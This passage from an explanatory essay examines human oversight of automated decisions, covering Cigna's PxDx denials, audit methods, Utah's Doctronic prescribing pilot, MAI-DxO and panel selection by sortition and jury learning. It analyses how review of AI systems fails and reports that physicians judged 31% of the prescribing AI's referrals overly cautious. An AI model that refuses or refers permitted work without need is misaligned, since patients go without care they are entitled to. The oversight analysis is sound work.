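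One patient who did appeal, the physician Nick van Terheyden, had received a $350 bill for a blood test that found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. An independent doctor then read his record and found that the test was necessary, and Cigna paid. The case shows that a second internal review can uphold a mistaken denial, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate for the other 300,000 denials.

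Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the description of doctors denying claims without examining them. It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so no patient lost care.

Healthcare Dive reported that the story led to investigations by a US House committee and by state and federal regulators. Patients also sued in California, and Cigna told CBS News that the case was "highly questionable." In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let much of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that an algorithm's decision does not satisfy that promise merely because a medical director "pushes the button."

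At that stage the judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna did. He also found that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx. By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the patients planned to ask in October for permission to sue on behalf of a larger group. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

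### Testing the remedies

Blind review prevents automation bias, because the panel decides each claim without seeing the software's answer. It should also help with rare errors, because an examiner who searches the software's decisions for mistakes expects to find almost none, whereas one who decides claims afresh expects to refuse many. A claim is flagged only afterwards, if the panel's verdict differs from the software's. However, blind review produces more false flags on claims that could reasonably be decided either way.

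Reviewers who decide first can still be misled if they then see the software's answer and can change their minds. Participants in the radiography study worked this way, and incorrect feedback made them less accurate. The agency should therefore use the first verdict for its audit and record any revision separately.

Explanations of the software's reasoning do not reliably protect reviewers from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

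The agency can also plant files with known errors in the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. This may make reviewers more alert, but its main value is in measuring their detection rate under real conditions. About 80 planted errors would be enough to measure a detection rate of 70% to within 10 percentage points. The correction is most sensitive to the false-flag rate, which is harder to measure. The agency would need about 1,100 files that it knows to be correct to measure a false-flag rate of 3% to within one percentage point. Somebody has already recognised every planted error, so reviewers probably detect a smaller share of subtle errors than of planted ones.

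A second reader can help a great deal if the two make unrelated mistakes. Suppose two reviewers with the rates above read all 1,000 files separately, and a third, equally good, settles the 65 or so on which they split:

detection rate = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

false-flag rate = 0.03³ + 3 × 0.03² × 0.97 ≈ 0.26%

The panel would flag about 16 real errors and 3 correct decisions, so 86% of its flags would be right, up from a third. It would also need slightly more than twice as many readings. As with votes on training labels, the gain shrinks when reviewers make the same mistakes.

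Minimum review times can prevent reviews as fast as Cigna's. If each of its 300,000 denials had required five minutes, the doctors would have spent 25,000 hours on them (about two months of full-time work for 75 doctors) instead of 100. But minimum times don't ensure that anybody is reading, and it is unclear how much extra time helps once reviewers do open the file. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure and automation bias as mixed. A better test is whether the fastest reviewers miss more of the planted errors.

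Reviewers should also be independent of the vendor and of any manager whose budget depends on the result. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. An independent examiner has less reason to hurry or overlook a fault, but can still defer to the software, miss rare errors and disagree with colleagues. An audit needs independence to be credible, but blind review, planted errors and a second reader do more to make it accurate.

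### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Some critics think that requiring human review can make matters worse. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that direct governments to keep people involved in automated decisions. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for, since experiments show that they often follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice.

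The requirement also does harm, because it lets a government adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm it might otherwise have rejected, on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes. When the person misses them, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before adoption.

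This argument applies well to Cigna's bulk denials, although Cigna is a private company. A doctor's signature made each denial letter look like a medical judgment, and patients could not easily find out how little time the doctor had spent on their case.

Courts can refuse to accept a signature as review. The California judge did so when he ruled on Cigna's motion, and the UK's data protection regulator takes a similar view in its draft guidance on meaningful involvement. This answers only part of the objection, because legal standards offer little protection if nobody measures what reviewers do. The Cigna case began only after journalists obtained internal documents, about a decade after the company adopted the system.

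Another reply is that bad oversight may still be better than none. Without an examiner, a claimant whose file contains another person's X-ray may have nobody to turn to. This is a good reason to keep letting claimants appeal to a human, but it doesn't justify adopting the software. Green argues that the agency may be choosing between reviewed software and no software, and the promise of review can lead it to adopt the software.

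A defender of expert panels can also argue that Green's evidence mostly concerns people who handle cases one at a time with an algorithm's advice in front of them. A panel avoids much of that problem if it reviews a random sample without seeing the answers and the agency has measured its detection rate. Such a panel also produces the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to provide. His objection still applies if the agency launches the software first and treats having a panel as proof of safety.

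### When the system outperforms its reviewers

All these remedies assume that experts can recognize a better answer. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents as outperforming physicians at diagnosis. On typical emergency department cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials.

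In the test that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the AI system starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case and makes up a realistic result if the case contains none. When the system gives its final diagnosis, an automated judge, which can make errors, scores it against the known answer.

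The comparison has limits. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the physicians worked alone, not in specialist teams, and that simulated cases can't show whether patients would do better. Reference materials also mattered, since physicians without them scored only 22% on the hard cases. Even so, the gap is large enough to undermine an audit that uses a single physician's diagnosis as the reference standard.

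Suppose a physician flags every diagnosis that differs from their own. In 100 typical emergency cases, the system is right 80 times, and the physician reaches the correct diagnosis in at most 47 of those 80. The physician would wrongly flag at least 33 of the system's 80 correct diagnoses, or 41%. On the very hard cases, the rate would be at least 57%. Blind review fails here because it depends on the reviewer being able to reach the right answer.

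Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. If software suggests a rare infection that a doctor would never have thought of, the doctor can still ask whether the patient visited a region where it occurs and order a blood test for it. A benefits examiner can check the software's account of a medical report against the report itself. These checks work when some piece of evidence can settle the question. They work less well for omissions, because a diagnosis may fit every result in the file even though one that neither the doctor nor the software considered fits better.

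Trials of doctors working with AI suggest that giving people the final say doesn't reliably improve on a strong system's decisions. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, an older language model, showed no significantly better diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether its opinion came before or after their own, but the trial did not show that they outperformed the AI alone.

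When a system outperforms individual experts, the panel should rely as much as possible on evidence that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as a biopsy or a later confirmed diagnosis. It can also check for invented facts, ignored test results and broken rules. Disability claims have no equivalent of a biopsy, so if software became better than examiners at judging who can work, a panel might find it very hard to tell.

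Experts may still be useful as reviewers, because a better system can still make many errors. MAI-DxO was wrong in 20% of the emergency cases. If reviewers caught 70% of those errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct diagnoses, 85% of their flags would be right, compared with about a third if only 2% of diagnoses were wrong. It is unknown whether physicians could achieve those rates on cases they often can't diagnose themselves, because the reported scores measure how well they diagnose, not how well they review a diagnosis. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but it will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones, which again tests how well they diagnose.

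## What happened when Utah tied AI prescribing to physician review?

In January 2026 Utah publicly launched a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), no other state had let software do this. The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York startup, and each renewal costs the patient $4. Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI products. In return, Doctronic agreed that physicians would check the system's decisions, closely at first and less closely later.

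### What Doctronic agreed to

The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in their health. Doctronic's software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. If a case falls outside its guidelines, it refers the patient to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

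Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fortune (2026) later reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) also described a separate quota for each drug class. The signed agreement, however, gives the figure twice, both times as a number of patients and without mentioning drug classes. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state and the company may have adopted the stricter rule after signing.

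The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so a quota of 250 reviews for each class would require at least 2,250 reviews before release and would provide evidence about every class. The signed rule spreads 250 patients over about 190 drugs, so a class that accounts for 4% of patients would contribute ten. As with the benefits agency's rare illness, ten cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

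### Benchmarks without pass marks

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in the first phase: how often the software approves eligible requests, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add requests for a human physician, customer satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no passing score for any of these measures, so Doctronic would satisfy it whether physicians agreed with the software 80% or 99% of the time.

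State officials wrote in April that Doctronic had to demonstrate "consistent safety" before it could leave the first phase, and that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. But no number was fixed in advance, so they have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results. Several of the benchmarks also have little to do with safety. A high approval rate, for example, helps Doctronic's business whether or not the approvals are sound.

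Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans had matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases in a company study of 500 urgent-care visits. This was weak evidence about the pilot, because urgent care differs from renewing a blood-pressure drug, and the pilot's own figure was lower.

### The first five months

Utah published results in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

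A second physician then reviewed that 9%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic has publicly called this 97% agreement with human doctors, but 91% is the better measure of how the software performed.

In an illustration with 1,000 recommended renewals, the first physician accepts 910 and questions 90. The second physician reads only those 90, accepts 60 and shares the objection to 30, which raises the acceptance rate from 91% to 97%. Accepting all 90 without reading them would have raised the rate to 100%, and rejecting all 90 would have left it at 91%. The second physician can't lower the rate because they never see the 910 renewals that the first one accepted.

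Now suppose the second physician reads all 1,000 and is exactly as strict as the first. They would question 90, of which the first physician also questioned 30 and accepted 60. Both physicians would accept only 850. The same reviews would give a rate of 97% if one approval is enough and 85% if a renewal needs two. The physicians' kappa would be about 0.27, which is poor.

The 85% figure is based on the assumption that the two physicians are equally strict. Doctronic could test this by sending the second physician a random 10% of the first one's approvals.

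Taking a second look at objections makes sense for deciding whether a patient gets the medicine, because some objections are needless. But it is a poor way to measure errors because, as in the X-ray audits, nobody rereads the cases in which the software and the first physician made the same mistake.

Physicians considered 69% of the software's referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. That is about 87 overly cautious referrals per 1,000 requests, compared with about 22 recommended renewals that both physicians questioned. The AI office welcomed the caution and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The earlier reviews would then apply to an older version, and the agreement does not require the first phase to restart after such a change.

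### What the quotas can detect

Even if physicians had found no errors in the first 250 cases, the true error rate could still have been as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. This upper limit rises to 1.7% if reviewers notice only 70% of errors. Oskowitz told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. If 20,000 patients each had one renewal, a 1.2% error rate would mean 240 wrong renewals. If physicians found no errors in all 1,250 cases through the second phase, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, assuming they missed none.

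Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that Doctronic reported to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published on 22 October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. If the AI completed all 13, they made up more than 2% of its completed renewals.

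The figure of 600 is hard to reconcile with a system that recommends renewal 72% of the time. The 72% may leave out requests that never reached a decision, for example because the drug was not on the list.

Doctronic's own physicians produced the May results. By October the state had ten volunteer clinicians reviewing the company's figures, but no official auditor. The volunteers have less reason than the company's staff to overlook a fault, so their judgments of the 13 renewals and a sample of those the first physician accepted would be better evidence than another agreement rate from Doctronic.

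A physician who reads every renewal before release can stop a faulty one. In the third phase, most renewals would go straight to the pharmacy. At the pilot's average of 257 requests a month, a 5–10% sample is only 13 to 26 cases. If 1% of renewals were wrong, a month's sample would have a 12% to 23% chance of including at least one of them. If Doctronic sampled only renewals that the AI completed, the sample would shrink to at most three to seven cases a month.

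The 13 disputed renewals are another way to judge the quota. If physicians had read a random 5% of renewals over those nine months, they would have had a 51% chance of seeing none of the 13. With a 10% sample, the chance would have been 25%.

Reviewing a fixed percentage of renewals works better for a large service than a small one. At 20,000 renewals a month, 5% would be 1,000 reviews, which is plenty to detect an error rate of 1%. At 257 a month, the state could ask for all of them to be reviewed, since one physician would read only eight or nine a day. Setting a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage would cover both situations.

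### The licensing board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that a refill is also a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. A patient who keeps getting refills without these checks may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

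State officials refused the next day. In their letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, objected that the board should have acted in a public meeting, and invited it to review the pilot's data.

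This answer is good only for the first phase. The state medical board was worried about renewals that no physician authorises, which the later phases are meant to introduce. The state also treated the board as an adviser, although the agreement had said the board would receive the benchmark results. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot. Physicians who comment before launch cannot stop the pilot afterwards, because the agreement allows only the AI office and Doctronic to end it early.

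Relations between the AI office and the licensing board have since improved somewhat. They set up a joint working group, and the office began an independent review of the results. The review partly addresses an objection Michelle Mello of Stanford raised in March, that nobody planned an independent evaluation after deployment (Freeman Spogli Institute, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). In June the 163,000-member American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

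The federal Food and Drug Administration does not oversee the pilot, according to the US consumer group Public Citizen, even though an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that the chatbot should probably count as a medical device.

### What the software and its reviewers cannot see

Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses or notes from a recent hospital stay. In a 6 May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full health record before renewing any prescription.

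One option was to require either the record or a free telehealth visit. The office preferred a milder rule: Doctronic would recommend one or the other and ask patients for a reason if they declined. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot was meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Ordinary refills also don't always get a thorough review. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on dispensing records, and covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review.

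The office conceded that these comparisons are imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. It also accepted that missing test results matter most in long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers.

The office's claim that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring is harder to accept. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which kidney tests are relevant according to the memorandum itself, and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests for safe use. In the same memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring laboratory results on file for several blood thinners. These changes are sensible, but they show that the original list included drugs for which a fill record was not enough.

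The missing records also weaken the physicians' review, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the software and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as an agreement. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The first-round objections (9%) were all requests for more information, and the second physician considered most of those requests unnecessary.

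To measure what physicians miss by reviewing renewals without the full patient record, Utah could obtain the records of a random sample of consenting patients after the software has made its decisions. Physicians would judge each renewal twice, first with only the software's information and then with the full record, and the state would calculate the share of judgments that changed.

The memorandum also covered who pays for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but terms like these could make those remedies hard to use.

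### The case for wider access

Running out of medicine can also harm a patient, and a review that counts only bad renewals misses that harm. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The AI office notes that a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while Doctronic's founders say that a renewal usually takes less than 30 minutes.

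The office also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. These figures do not show how many deaths $4 renewals would prevent. People who find and use an online service might have obtained their medicine anyway, and some may skip a visit where a doctor would have noticed another health problem.

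After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It also reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor-to-moderate at worst.

Better access is a stronger reason to run the pilot than to loosen physician review quickly. Patients in the first phase could already request a renewal at any hour without an appointment, though a physician's check added some delay and cost. If Doctronic wants to drop that check, it should show how many more patients would get their medicine without it.

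### Acne prescriptions and other new pilots

Utah approved more systems before it had final results. By June it had allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three pilots added in October: first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

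Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the software starts a treatment that no doctor has previously chosen. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

These quotas are less than half the size of Doctronic's. If reviewers found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. With no errors in 500 cases, it could be as high as 0.6%. Nolla's software also has a harder task, because it must determine whether the patient has acne, while Doctronic's starts from another clinician's prescription. The main argument for the smaller quotas is that Nolla's software can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments,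 so a typical mistake should do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also brought in outside evaluators. The evaluators could correct the main weakness of the Doctronic data if they choose the cases themselves and recheck some of the renewals that the company's physicians approved.

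## How can a panel represent the people affected?

Utah's medical licensing board learned about AI prescribing only after the pilot had started, so the state couldn't hear the board's objections beforehand. Patients could have raised objections too. They may know better than a physician why someone would forget to mention a new kidney problem or give up halfway through a list of questions. A benefits panel of skilled, independent examiners lacks similar knowledge if none of them has ever had to apply for benefits.

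### Skill, experience and mandate

A panel member can contribute professional skill, experience of being subject to the decision, or a mandate to speak for others. An examiner has the skill to tell whether a medical report supports a refusal. A claimant with severe depression may know from experience that the illness makes people miss appointments. Software that treats missed appointments as a sign of good health will therefore refuse some people because they are ill. Neither the examiner nor the claimant can agree on behalf of all claimants to accept more wrongful refusals in exchange for faster decisions. That requires a mandate, which the members of a claimants' association could give by electing a representative.

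Checking whether a label matches a file, or whether a decision broke a rule, mostly takes skill. Deciding what to look for and which errors are most serious also takes experience. Choosing the error rate at which the agency must switch off its software requires a mandate, because the errors will affect other people. The agency's leaders have a legal mandate, but they also have a budget to protect.

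An audit can miss harms when the people affected don't help choose what it measures. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the law covers race, ethnicity and sex. Advocates who asked why it left out disability were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. An auditor could therefore follow the law without learning whether a tool rejects deaf applicants. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said at the same workshop that frontline workers and community members rarely get to shape how AI projects measure success. He recommended involving people who know the field before anyone builds the tool.

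### Choosing the members

The simplest way to form a panel is for the agency to appoint its members. The agency can check each candidate's qualifications, but it can also pick people who are unlikely to object. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, or algorithm advisory council, consists of academic experts led by a professor of public innovation. Their expertise helps them assess an algorithm but doesn't give them a mandate from the residents it affects.

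Organisations such as a claimants' association or a disability charity can instead nominate members. These nominees may have a real mandate, and they don't owe their seats to the agency. But many claimants belong to no organisation, and a charity for one illness may know little about another. The agency can combine appointment or nomination with quotas, which reserve seats for particular groups, but somebody still has to choose who fills them.

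Sortition chooses panel members by lottery, which makes it hard to pack the panel with friends. Governments use sortition for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers typically mail invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people, and 2% to 5% accept. According to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), two assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

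A plain lottery often leaves out small groups. Suppose 5% of claimants have a rare illness and the agency draws 12 claimants at random. The chance that none of the 12 has the illness is:

0.95^12 ≈ 54%

If 5% of claimants have a particular illness, a randomly selected panel would need 59 members for a 95% chance of including at least one person who has it. If people with the illness accept invitations half as often as other claimants, they make up 2.6% of the volunteers, and the chance that a panel of 12 has none of them rises from 54% to 73%.

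A panel can reserve a seat for a small group to make sure it is represented, much as an audit can draw extra files from a small group. On a panel of 12, that seat gives the group 8.3% of the votes, more than its share of claimants, but one person can't reflect the range of opinion within the group.

### How LEXIMIN meets the quotas

The agency can hold a separate draw for each group if the quotas cover only one trait. But most panels need quotas on several traits at once, so each person's selection affects who else can join.

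For example, a two-person panel might need one man and one woman, only one of whom has a degree. Twelve people volunteer: eight women and two men with degrees, and one woman and one man without. The panel must then be either one of the eight women with degrees and the man without one, or one of the two men with degrees and the woman without one.

Older selection methods added one person at a time, in an order meant to avoid breaking a quota later. Suppose selection starts with the scarcest trait, and a coin toss decides between the two volunteers without degrees. Half the time the man is picked, and one of the eight women with degrees joins him. Each of these women has a 6.25% chance of serving, while each man with a degree has a 25% chance.

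Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. In this example it picks a woman with a degree 80% of the time and a man with a degree 20% of the time, so each of the ten volunteers with degrees has a 10% chance. No method could guarantee each of them a higher chance, because only one of the ten can serve.

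Hundreds of volunteers can form too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then finds the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it and recalculates. It repeats this until no other panel would help, then draws a panel from the final lottery. On the records of ten real assemblies, this took between one second and 67 minutes.

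In nine of the ten assemblies, a widely used older algorithm gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of selection. For one panel with 30 seats and 321 volunteers, the average chance was 9.3%. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 4.7%. The people with the lowest chances tended to have many traits common among the volunteers. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) had warned that such methods could exclude everyone with a particular combination of traits.

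The final draw can also take place in public. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped convert LEXIMIN's lottery into 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines picked the three digits of the winning number. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on, so someone on 47 of them knew their chance of being chosen was 4.7%.

Volunteers might lie about their traits. In the 12-person example, a man who hides his degree raises his chance of selection from 10% to 44%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses an algorithm that minimises the highest chance instead. This reduces the gain from lying but often leaves many people with no chance of selection. The benefits agency could prevent some lies by checking volunteers' claims about illnesses and past decisions against its own records.

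*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes choosing panels as randomly as the quotas allow. This is equivalent to drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas, but the new algorithm is much faster. In the 12-person example, the method would give people the same chances of selection as LEXIMIN, although it is not designed to equalise those chances in general.

Quotas for separate traits don't guarantee that a panel will include people with particular combinations of those traits. A panel could meet quotas for six women and three people with psychiatric illness but include no women with psychiatric illness. In the one assembly where Flanigan and colleagues examined this, LEXIMIN represented such combinations about as accurately as the older algorithm. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes quotas for combinations, such as gender and race together, but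 each added quota makes it harder to find a suitable panel.

Members may also drop out, especially if they are seriously ill. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) cites recent research on replacing them. The agency could prepare by drawing substitutes at the start.

### Combining the verdicts

Giving affected people seats on the panel may achieve little if the other members can outvote them. Suppose three of the 12 members have claimed benefits for psychiatric illness, and the panel must decide whether the software may count missed appointments against claimants. Eight members find this acceptable and four object, including all three who have claimed these benefits.

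Suppose a panel of twelve votes eight to four to continue a practice. The practice continues under a simple majority rule, but it stops if continuing requires three-quarters of the panel, or nine votes. If the rules instead require three-quarters to stop an existing practice, it continues. A supermajority rule favours whatever happens when the panel can't agree, so the agency has to decide what that default is before anyone votes. When a practice could leave people without an income, there is a good case for requiring the larger majority to continue it.

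Another rule lets a group force a second review if most of its members object. The three members could then have the agency pull 100 files in which the software counted missed appointments and check how often illness was the reason. This lets a small group obtain evidence without giving it a veto. If illness explained the missed appointments in 60 of the 100 files, some of the other eight members might change their minds.

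This right needs a threshold, or the panel will spend much of its time on second reviews. Suppose each of the 12 members wrongly objects to 3% of sound decisions, and their mistakes are independent. If a single objection is enough, about 31% of sound decisions will get a second review. If the panel consists of four groups of three and a review requires two objections from the same group, the share falls to about 1%.

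Whichever rule it uses, the agency can publish the votes by group. In this case the panel voted eight to four to accept the practice, but all three members with psychiatric claims voted against it. Three people are a very small sample, though. Even if half of all psychiatric claimants accepted the practice, three chosen at random would all object 12.5% of the time. The split is therefore only weak evidence of what psychiatric claimants think, but it gives the agency good reason to ask more of them.

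Votes are less useful for questions of fact. If the question is whether the software relied on another person's X-ray, the name on the X-ray is better evidence than a vote.

### Jury learning

Twelve people cannot meet to discuss each of 100,000 decisions a month. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes simulating the panel instead. A model predicts how individual people would judge a new case, and a designer chooses whose predicted votes count. The Dawid–Skene method for combining labels gives more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate, but jury learning is meant for questions on which groups of people disagree about the right answer.

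Gordon and colleagues demonstrated the method on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters also reported their gender, race, politics and other traits. The model learned to predict each rater's scores from the text of the comments, the rater's traits and the rater's own answers, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like.

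To use the model, a designer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries of raters with that makeup and predicts how each rater would score the comment. It averages the scores within each jury and uses the median of the 100 averages.

On average, the predictions differed from a rater's real score by 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that predicts the same score for everyone. The average error fell even more for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

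Content moderators then designed juries for an imaginary platform, and the researchers analysed 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original data, and using them changed about 14% of the decisions. Raters disagreed more about the comments whose classification changed than about the others. The choice of jury therefore matters, but the experiment can't show that the new decisions were better, because there is no agreed right answer to compare them with.

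The method gives the designer a lot of power. Suppose the model predicts that one group would score a comment 0.8 and another would score it 1.8, and the platform removes comments that average 1 or more. A jury with ten members from the more tolerant group and two from the stricter group averages 0.97, so the comment stays up. Giving one of the ten seats to the stricter group raises the average to 1.05, and the comment comes down. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change to a jury's composition that would reverse a decision. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that people can challenge it.

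Consent is also a problem, because the raters agreed to score some comments, not to sit on any number of simulated juries. On those juries, they can't hear new evidence, change their minds or refuse to take part. If the benefits agency used the method, it might tell a refused claimant that people like her had approved the decision, when none of them had read her file. Gordon and colleagues also warn that the method could leak private traits such as sexual orientation, and that platforms could use a jury to avoid blame for their own decisions.

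The agency could reduce the problem by asking panel members for permission to simulate them for a stated purpose. It could show them their predicted votes and let them correct the predictions or withdraw. Gordon and colleagues describe an earlier project, WeBuildAI, in which participants took a more active role by designing models of their own beliefs. A larger algorithm then gave each model one vote. Still, permission from 12 claimants does not authorize anyone to speak for the rest. Simulated votes are better suited to finding cases that a real panel should discuss than to deciding them.

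### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam asked benefits recipients about a welfare system before launching it, then tested the system thoroughly enough to check some of their fears. Work on the system, called Smart Check, began in 2019. The software scored welfare applications to select which ones investigators should examine, a choice caseworkers had previously made. Investigators can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced, and an investigation may delay payments.

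The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, reports that more than half of the city's investigations of welfare applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped software would send fewer people to investigators and find more of the real errors. It trained a model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits.

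In autumn 2021 Amsterdam city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefits recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that the software was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents the city's projects, the council also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved it.

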